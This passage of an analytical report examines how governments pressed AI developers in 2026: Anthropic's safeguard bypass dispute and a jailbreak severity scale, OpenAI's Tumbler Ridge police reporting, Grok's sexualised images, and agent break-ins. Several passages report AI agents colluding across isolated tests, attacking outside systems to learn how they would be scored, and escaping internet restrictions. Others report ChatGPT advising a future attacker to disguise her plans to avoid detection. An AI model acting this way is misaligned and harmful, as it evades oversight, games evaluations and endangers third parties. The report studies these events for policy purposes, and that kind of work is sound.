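| Did officials ask before they threatened? | They spent hours "begging" the company to work with them (a senior White House official) | They declared a 90-minute deadline and never asked (a person close to the company) |

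The two answers about refusal in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) may describe the same conversation. Even on the officials' account, Amodei asked for time and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Someone who wanted Fable offline that afternoon would have taken this as a refusal.

The accounts of the deadline can also be reconciled if officials set one, let it pass and kept pleading. An Anthropic source told Axios that the 90-minute warning came at 1pm, so it would have expired at 2:30pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. But one official said the hours of persuasion were *early* on Friday, whereas a person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei at around noon, a conflict that phone records would settle.

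Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore had written evidence by the evening, but had to guess whether officials were relying on the same document.

Officials may also have had a reason they didn't mention. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the controls were partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access with it, according to the Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. If both accounts are true, Amodei answered only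 part of the government's case on the calls.

### How much did the bypass prove?

The government relied heavily on Anthropic's own statements about its technology. The company had called models of the Mythos class too dangerous for general release, and officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. If Fable's safeguards kept dangerous abilities from the public, a way past them was alarming even if Amazon's researchers had done nothing harmful with it. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and longstanding critic of Anthropic, said the administration was bewildered that the company wouldn't comply with the kind of safety request it had always called its highest priority.

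Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It said that several weaker models had found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. Fable had also produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She wrote that the tests used software with flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted, so they provided little evidence about finding new ones. Dozens of security and AI specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to *Your Cheat Sheet to Anthropic’s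 White House Drama* (2026). Their view of the evidence deserves less weight than hers, because she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Amazon's report was good evidence that a safeguard could be bypassed. But if weaker models would have given the same output, the report did little to show that Fable would help an attacker do something new. Anthropic could accept that the bypass worked and hardly change its estimate of the harm.

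In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested an experiment to test the disputed claim that the bypass unlocked Mythos's abilities. People would search real, unrepaired software for a serious flaw that Mythos had found and weaker models had missed. They wouldn't know where the flaw was, and some would use Fable with the bypass while others used the weaker models. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt with Fable would succeed eight times in ten if the claim were true and one time in ten if it were false. One success would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by eight, and one failure would divide them by 4.5. Anthropic's account of its own tests doesn't mention a trial like this. The comparisons it describes used the flaws in Amazon's report, which were easy enough for weaker models to find.

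Mowshowitz thought the evidence against Fable was worthless but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked. A developer can withdraw a model temporarily without agreeing that it is dangerous, which allows time to find out who is right.

### Why the calls failed

The talks that followed make a useful comparison, since the developer and the disputed finding were the same.

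| | Calls on 12 June | Talks from 14 June |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low, as Anthropic had a settled view of narrow bypasses | Low about this bypass, higher about how to grade bypasses in general |
| Trusted messenger | Cabinet members in an administration that was fighting the company in court | Technical staff, with CAISI and Amazon also involved |
| Deliberative argument | Both sides gave reasons, but with almost no time to check them | Joint review of the report, and tests of old and new safeguards |
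| Private setting | Yes, though participants described the calls to reporters within a day | Closed meetings during a very public dispute |
| Threat | A deadline, then an order | Controls already in force |

The failed calls were at least as private as the talks that ended in a deal. Before the order, Amodei could have given way with few people knowing, by pausing Fable and saying it was for maintenance, but he didn't think his position was wrong.

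The 90-minute deadline made argument much harder. Herrera and Nolan report that officials demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or remove the models. Nobody could have trained and tested a new filter in that time, so in practice Anthropic could only choose whether to withdraw the models. The deadline doesn't explain why Anthropic thought the finding was minor, because the company still thought so on 30 June, after more than two weeks of studying the evidence. More time on 12 June probably wouldn't have persuaded Anthropic of the danger, but it might have let the company offer the new safeguard that officials later accepted.

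The disputed evidence mattered more to the disagreement itself. Officials asked for something very expensive and supported the request with a verbal description and the NSA's agreement. That could have been enough from a messenger Anthropic trusted. Anthropic also risked losing more than a few days' revenue. It had filed to list its shares, and it feared that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, every developer would have to stop releasing models. This precedent is part of c in the decision rule.

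The poor relationship reduced trust in both directions. An official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic another chance and now felt that "they screwed us". So when Anthropic offered reassurances, officials already suspected it of taking risks and hiding behind technicalities. After the shutdown, the company enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", so her expertise was unlikely to help. The White House and Sacks both denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the export controls.

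Despite bad relations with the government, Anthropic had agreed to a smaller request around the start of June to cut off SK Telecom's access to Mythos. Officials suspected the South Korean company of having ties to China, which it denied. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* cites sources who say Anthropic complied immediately and the government made no threat. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls at that point. The account from WIRED's sources suggests that a simple request from distrusted officials was enough when it affected one customer. But if the White House is right, Anthropic had been warned about export controls two weeks before the Fable calls and still misjudged how likely they were.

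### Eighteen days under export controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington on Sunday 14 June, and the Commerce Department planned to meet three of them the next day. Conditions for persuasion were better than on the calls, because specialists would be in the room with time to go through the report. But Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

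By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on an agreement that would restore access and set out how to judge future bypasses. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials knew who would be using it. On 30 June, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned to the public the next day.

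The government seems to have changed its position as well. It accepted a model whose safeguards, by Anthropic's account, people could still bypass in minor ways. If the press was right about the earlier demand, officials had dropped it. Anthropic's engineers may have persuaded them that it was unachievable. Officials had other reasons to settle. American companies had lost a tool for defending their software, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had asked for an exemption and been refused. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

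### What Anthropic changed

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well even of the safeguards that had led to the order.

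Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- Officials will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the testers.
- The company will notify officials quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
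- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic says the commitments combine new proposals with nearly two years of existing cooperation, but it doesn't say which parts are new. Outsiders can check that the classifier exists by trying to use Fable, but the other changes are mostly promises about later models.

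The company maintained throughout that Amazon's technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had involved only routine defensive work. It changed its safeguard without agreeing that the old one had been dangerous. In the decision rule, pH for this bypass stayed close to zero, while keeping the models offline was costing far more than a new classifier would. The change was therefore a response to pressure, though the two sides may have used argument to decide which repair would satisfy them both.

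Anthropic might eventually have fixed the bypass without an order, as developers had fixed problems that other testers found, but it would have been much less likely to take Fable offline. The order clearly caused the shutdown, probably sped up the repair, and may have caused only part of the wider cooperation.

### A common scale for bypasses

The dispute also left both sides wanting an agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

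An assessor scores a bypass on four things:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been a serious bypass. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

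If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero too. The draft therefore builds in the company's main argument from June, that a bypass should count only for what it adds to existing tools. This principle is reasonable, and CNAS independently proposed judging bypasses partly by whether they unlock abilities that are already available. But officials who worry that even a small bypass shows a weak safeguard may want such findings to score higher.

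It also matters who does the scoring, because officials could easily distrust a score from the developer. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process to reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other developers' models and match the response to the risk. If both sides had accepted the scale and the tester, the June argument could have been about whether Fable outperformed other models, a question an experiment can answer. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a framework might have prevented the export controls.

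### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day officials partly restored Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It released the model to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had shown officials the model beforehand and said it was limiting the release at their request.

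There is no public record of a threat to OpenAI, but the company had little need of one. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had a similar model. After the Fable order, an official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on one test of hacking skill.

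OpenAI gave two kinds of reason in the same announcement. It said it disliked this sort of government access process but accepted it as the best route to a wide release within weeks, a reason based on what it expected the government to do. It also said that tests couldn't capture every way people might misuse the model, and that this uncertainty was one reason for releasing it in stages. Both may be true, but we can't tell from the announcement whether the uncertainty alone would have led OpenAI to stage the release, because OpenAI wrote the announcement two weeks after the Fable order.

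The request was also much easier to accept. Anthropic would have had to take a product away from the public and appear to admit a mistake, while OpenAI only had to delay one that most customers had never used. Because its closest rival's model was offline, OpenAI would also have lost less business than usual from a short delay. In July, OpenAI announced a wide release. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, which kept the process formally voluntary.

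### What one case can show

This one case is enough to show that private talks don't always persuade a developer, since the talks here didn't produce agreement. It also shows that a developer can add a safeguard without being persuaded, since Anthropic did so while still rejecting the government's view of the danger.

The case can't show how often officials' arguments fail under better conditions. The calls combined a tight deadline, incomplete evidence, distrust and a very expensive request, and any two of these might have been enough to make them fail. Outsiders also rarely learn this much. The SK Telecom request went smoothly and became public only because of the later fight, and many more like it may have gone unreported.

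Two kinds of evidence would make the case more informative. Notes of the calls would show whether officials offered Anthropic a pause with a route back to the market or only a deadline. Anthropic has also said it will refine the new classifier to block fewer harmless requests. If it loosens the classifier, CAISI's test results from before and after the change would help show whether engineers had found a more precise filter or dropped a safeguard they never thought necessary.

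## Case reports after public harm: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Grok's sexualised images

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June and had not told the police. A month before the shooting, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children. In both cases people had already been hurt and governments demanded changes within days, whereas in the Fable dispute the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether anyone was likely to be hurt.

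### What OpenAI staff argued about in 2025

OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. The user had described gun violence over several days, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some wanted to call the police. OpenAI's rule was to report a user only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company decided the account did not meet that standard and closed it without reporting the user.

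Staff disagreed that summer about the criteria for reporting users. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also relies on the Journal, describes a meeting where several departments reviewed about ten cases to settle them. The investigators wanted to report far more users than the 15 to 30 a year that OpenAI typically referred. The legal team wanted to give users more privacy, and Sam Altman had reportedly expressed the same view inside the company. Employees also debated the case of a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school. OpenAI didn't report him, and the employees knew of no violence by him since.

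OpenAI had a serious case for caution. It said that too many reports to police could harm young people and their families, for example if officers turned up unannounced, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). If, to use an invented figure, one in 500 flagged accounts belonged to someone who would attack, reporting all of them would lead to 499 unnecessary police inquiries for each attacker identified. Reading the messages closely doesn't settle whether finding one attacker justifies that many unnecessary inquiries.

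The investigators met most of Checkel's conditions. They were colleagues of the people they were trying to convince, they had studied the cases, and they were arguing in private about a fairly new problem. They still lost the argument over this account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a different reason, given in lawsuits filed in September 2026, which claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, the investigators were presenting evidence of danger to people whose main concern was the company's image.

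### Sixteen days from the shooting to the letter

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The shooting |
| 11 February | OpenAI meets a British Columbia official about opening an office and doesn't mention the account |
| 12 February | OpenAI asks the province for a police contact |
| 20 February | After a press report, OpenAI confirms the 2025 ban |
| 22 February | The federal AI minister's staff meet company representatives |
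| 23 February | The minister publicly summons OpenAI's safety executives |
| 24 February | Four ministers meet the executives, and one warns of government action |
| 26 February | OpenAI makes written commitments |
| 4 March | Altman agrees to further requests |

The meeting on 11 February had been arranged weeks earlier. According to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), the province complained that OpenAI hadn't told anyone in government that it might hold evidence about the shooting. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on its own initiative, but ministers learned about the account from the news.

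Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had no power to rewrite OpenAI's rules for contacting the police, and the country's privacy law didn't require companies to report troubling behaviour. He could summon executives, criticise them in public and work with colleagues on a new law. When he announced the summons, he mentioned bills on privacy and online harms already in development.

Solomon expressed disappointment that OpenAI's executives had presented "no substantial new safety measures" at the meeting on 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said ministers had told the company that if changes were "not forthcoming very quickly, the government is going to be making changes". Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* notes that he didn't say what those changes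 would be, and that two earlier attempts to pass an online harms law had failed. OpenAI therefore had reason to doubt that a law would soon follow the threat.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon two days later. O’Leary (2026) made four commitments:

- OpenAI would work with the government and experts on its criteria for telling the police about a user.
- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked.
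- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to help in their own area.
- OpenAI would get better at catching banned users who open new accounts, and would periodically review the thresholds its software uses to detect violent activity.

The last commitment followed OpenAI's discovery that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI found the account only after police released her name.

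Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. On 4 March he asked Altman to apply the new criteria to cases OpenAI had already flagged and to report any it had missed. Altman confirmed that this was under way, according to Ernst, in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, and Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Osman adds that the request covered everything flagged in the past year. OpenAI also agreed to provide a full report on its new systems for finding high-risk users.

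### The change that OpenAI says came first

All the written commitments came after the public anger, the summons and Fraser's warning. The ministers gave their reasons and made their threat in the same week, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Setting up a contact at the RCMP also takes little effort, so it wouldn't have required much persuasion or pressure.

The most important change may have come earlier. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting users "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI could report them. She said OpenAI would now report the account it had banned in June. If her dating is right, the criteria changed before the shooting and before any minister had complained. The investigators or the outside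 experts may have persuaded the company. Its lawyers may also have done so, since OpenAI was already facing American lawsuits over users who had died by suicide, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when it had changed its criteria, which makes it harder to check whether the change was voluntary. An early date would make it look voluntary, but would also raise the question of why OpenAI had not rechecked the accounts it had already banned. If it had done so when it relaxed the criteria, then by its own reasoning it would have reported the attacker before the shooting. The company may not have thought of looking back, or may have judged that it would take too much work. That makes the review of old cases Solomon's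 most valuable request, even if OpenAI had started it before he asked.

An earlier change would also explain the disappointing meeting. Executives who thought they had already fixed the problem would have had little new to offer, while the ministers needed something to announce.

Not everyone wanted OpenAI to report more people to the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that the public needed to know more about how companies decide whom to report. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national minimum standard because he didn't trust companies to set their own thresholds. Neither proposal depends on OpenAI having been persuaded. A report to the police in June might not have prevented the attack, since they already knew the attacker from mental health calls.

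### Signs that OpenAI is reporting more users

OpenAI had kept at least some of its promises by September. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, Solomon's office said the company was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases, but that it was "premature" to call this sufficient. The office's account is better evidence than OpenAI's own word, although Solomon also had an interest in showing that his intervention had worked. A few days earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) had said, in its summary of a lawsuit by British Columbia, that OpenAI never delivered the promised reforms. The minister's office contradicts this on the police contact and the review of past cases.

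On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times the 15 to 30 that the Journal's sources gave for the period before the shooting. Growth in ChatGPT's users can't plausibly explain a rise that large. The two figures may not count the same thing, because one comes from anonymous employees and the other from a company announcement that doesn't define a referral. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that the practice changed, but it doesn't show when it changed or whether the extra reports were justified.

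Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. To show that referrals were disrupting violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian authorities. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's questions but not ChatGPT's replies.

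He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so police must have detained him around 20 June. The report about him can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI made from July onwards. His case shows that the company was reporting users outside Canada by June, and that its reports could have serious consequences for someone no court had convicted.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026, so it won't show how practice changed around the time of the shooting unless OpenAI adds older figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already gives an exact count of child safety reports to an American clearing house, with 126,597 in the first half of 2026. A similar count of police referrals for each quarter since early 2025 would make it much easier to tell when practice changed.

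The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which advises the government and is separate from the American CAISI, could provide an independent check. OpenAI had written down its commitments in two days. Solomon said on 4 March that he would ask the institute to examine the company's model, and its review was still going on in late September, more than six months later.

### Grok's images and the regulators' response

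Grok replies to users' posts on the social network X. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, say people used it to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service. The contact with X was the closest thing to a private exchange before the public action began, but it lasted four days and Ofcom had told the press about it. Ofcom also demanded an explanation rather than trying to convince X that Grok's sexualised images were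 harmful.

On 9 January X began letting only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's replies. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims, saying it turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. Two days later, Bonta still sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. The European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, too late for that investigation to have caused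 either restriction. However, the Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok.

The stricter limit came within five days of the weaker one, after two countries had blocked the service and one regulator had opened an investigation. Nothing in that sequence suggests anyone at xAI had changed their mind about the images. Elon Musk, who controls the company, accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X. Because so many governments acted in the same week, the dates can't show whether the blocks, the investigations or the bad publicity mattered most.

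Later tests found that the restrictions only partly worked. Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, sometimes adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok still produced them in most attempts, both just after the announcement and in late January. It had largely stopped posting such images publicly on X, so xAI had fixed the part of the problem that was easiest for the public and regulators to see. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests, which showed that a stronger safeguard was technically possible. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after xAI gave them assurances. The UK data regulator's separate investigation was still open in October.

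### The four conditions after an incident

| | OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge | xAI after the Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low about the harm, high about whom to report | Low, as the images were public and rivals' chatbots refused to make them |
| Trusted messenger | Outside experts before the shooting, angry ministers after it | Regulators whose motives Musk attacked |
| Deliberative argument | Some, in two meetings and a letter | Little, mostly demands and orders |
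| Private setting | Closed meetings that ministers described to the press | Almost none |
| Threat | An unspecified law, and lawsuits | Blocks already in force, with fines possible |

An incident can reduce a developer's doubt about a danger without requiring it to trust anyone's warning. Suppose a developer has banned 1,000 users for violent messages and thinks it equally likely that one in 10,000 such users will kill someone or that one in 500 will. The chance of at least one killing by these users is about 10% at the lower rate and about 86% at the higher rate. If one of them kills someone, the developer should then treat the higher rate as about nine times as likely as the lower one. That evidence is as strong as the trusted tester's warning in the earlier example.

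But the developer could accept the second view and still think that 499 out of 500 reports would be unnecessary. The shooting made the danger more credible but didn't show OpenAI where to set its threshold. The company needed advice on that from psychologists and police officers, which it says it had started getting before the shooting. The xAI case raised no similar question, since hardly anyone argued that some other benefit justified undressing people without their consent. Officials had less to explain, so their failure to persuade xAI is little evidence of whether it would listen to a better argument on a harder question.

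Public harm also makes frank exchange harder. Ministers had to show an angry public they were being firm, so they reported their disappointment within hours of a closed meeting. OpenAI had to consider what the victims' families could use in court. British Columbia, which had been discussing a new office with OpenAI the day after the shooting, sued the company seven months later. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The RCMP said every company had complied with police requests, so OpenAI apparently gave the police the same material it withheld from a government that was about to sue it.

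The federal ministers didn't have the chat history, which limited what they could ask for. They knew that OpenAI had failed to call the police, and nearly all of their requests concerned that failure. In late September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom, and had advised her to present her plans as fiction to avoid being flagged again. Solomon had by then spent seven months negotiating over who should read dangerous conversations, and his office said he hadn't known about these.

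Five weeks after the Mother Jones report, OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and comparisons of the harm done. It also said it would restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers even when a question "appears harmless", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The timing suggests that the report or the lawsuits sped up these changes, though OpenAI may have started preparing them earlier.

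Referring users to the police and refusing dangerous requests are separate safeguards, and a company can improve one while the other remains weak. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that the company's referral process had improved since Tumbler Ridge. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a report submitted to the same inquiry by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. Those figures depend heavily on which questions the testers asked, but a government can repeat such a test without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. It could also run the test again a year later, when public alarm may have faded, as it did after the mining and NASA disasters.

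## Case report: the agent break-ins of 2026 and the commitments that followed

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own. OpenAI had meant to confine these agents to a test. Officials in the Fable dispute had to argue that a model might help an attacker, but nobody had to convince OpenAI that its models could attack another company, because they had already done so.

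Over the next ten weeks OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training, and OpenAI also let outsiders investigate and shelved a new model. Neither company had reported taking such expensive steps after routine government testing. There is no public sign that a regulator asked for these steps, though governments did ask questions. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls.

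### How the agents reached outside systems

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored, not at stealing the answers.

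That gave OpenAI a selfish reason to fix the problem, whether or not it cared what happened to Hugging Face. If agents can interfere with the scoring of a test, the developer can't trust its measurements of what they can do.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Meta among the companies that disclosed incidents.

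In June, OpenAI's agents also reached an Australian government health portal without permission. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article very critical of the big developers, claims that OpenAI's agents spent months probing government databases and posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Probing can mean anything from looking for a way in to getting in, so these reports don't all describe break-ins.

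### What the developers did first

The order of events is the best available evidence of whether officials prompted the changes.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and moved to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Disclosed three break-ins |
| By 4 August | UK data regulator (ICO) | Said it was monitoring the incidents |
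| 4 August | White House | Met developers about government testing |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research | Published reports on the July attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Announced that it had halted some testing and training |
| Early September | US Senate | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Amodei proposed embedded evaluators |
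| 20–25 September | OpenAI | Stopped a training run, then announced a wider pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Reported to be shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies and Trump | Signed the accord |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | An official confirmed an investigation |
| October | UK data regulator (ICO) | Announced enquiries |
| 3 December | Six companies and White House task force | Set dates for carrying out the accord |

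In August, OpenAI paused training that prepares models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not follow instructions, investigated the July attack alongside METR.

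Despite the pauses in August, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to the probing of US government sites. If the Associated Press is right, OpenAI also had reason to worry about how the US government would respond.

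Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Sam Altman told CNBC that "pacing our progress" sometimes meant "not training a model", according to AP.

These dates show that the first disclosures came before any publicly known official demand. They are weaker evidence that the developers paused without official prompting. By the time OpenAI announced the first pause, the White House had met the company, and the ICO had said it was in regular supervisory contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI and CAISI also talk to these developers routinely. An official could have suggested a pause in a conversation that neither side has mentioned.

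The White House meeting probably wasn't the cause, though. The companies agreed there to a voluntary framework for government review of their most advanced models, and the administration decided not to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The June executive order had given officials 60 days to write the framework, so the meeting was due around then whether or not any agent had escaped.

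A pause is also partly a practical necessity, because a company that has just learned that its test environment leaks can't safely run the same tests until it has repaired the leak. OpenAI's first pause was short, and the company began its largest run ten days after announcing the pause. The September pause and the shelved release are better evidence that its managers had changed their view of the danger, because by then customers and investors were expecting a product.

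### What each government asked

Officials mostly asked what had gone wrong. A developer can answer such questions fully without changing anything, although having to answer may reveal that it doesn't know something it should.

In early August the ICO told Reuters that it was "monitoring developments closely", as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*. In October it said it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI to establish what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place during recent tests and uses of agents. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries were still going on, and the ICO had not named any change that a developer had made because of them. It also asked the public to submit evidence by 20 November to help it write guidance and a statutory code of practice.

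AISI's inclusion is awkward because its work depends on developers' consent, and the ICO, which can fine those developers, was asking it about tests. The ICO may only have wanted to know how AISI runs its own tests. But a developer that expects the ICO to see AISI's records has a reason to show AISI less.

The EU, whose AI Act covers the safety of models directly, responded with information requests. Developers' visible reactions included arguing about who should write the rules, an effort to persuade the regulator at least as much as it was persuading them. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2 September 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry to lead on safety standards, alongside government oversight, and to coordinate the pace of development. The companies said this could prevent a "race to the bottom".

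The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law and can take companies to court. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. AI Central says the investigation concerns what the companies disclosed about the incidents and how they contained their agents, and that the FTC plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If both accounts are right, the FTC must have started with some other concern and widened the investigation later.

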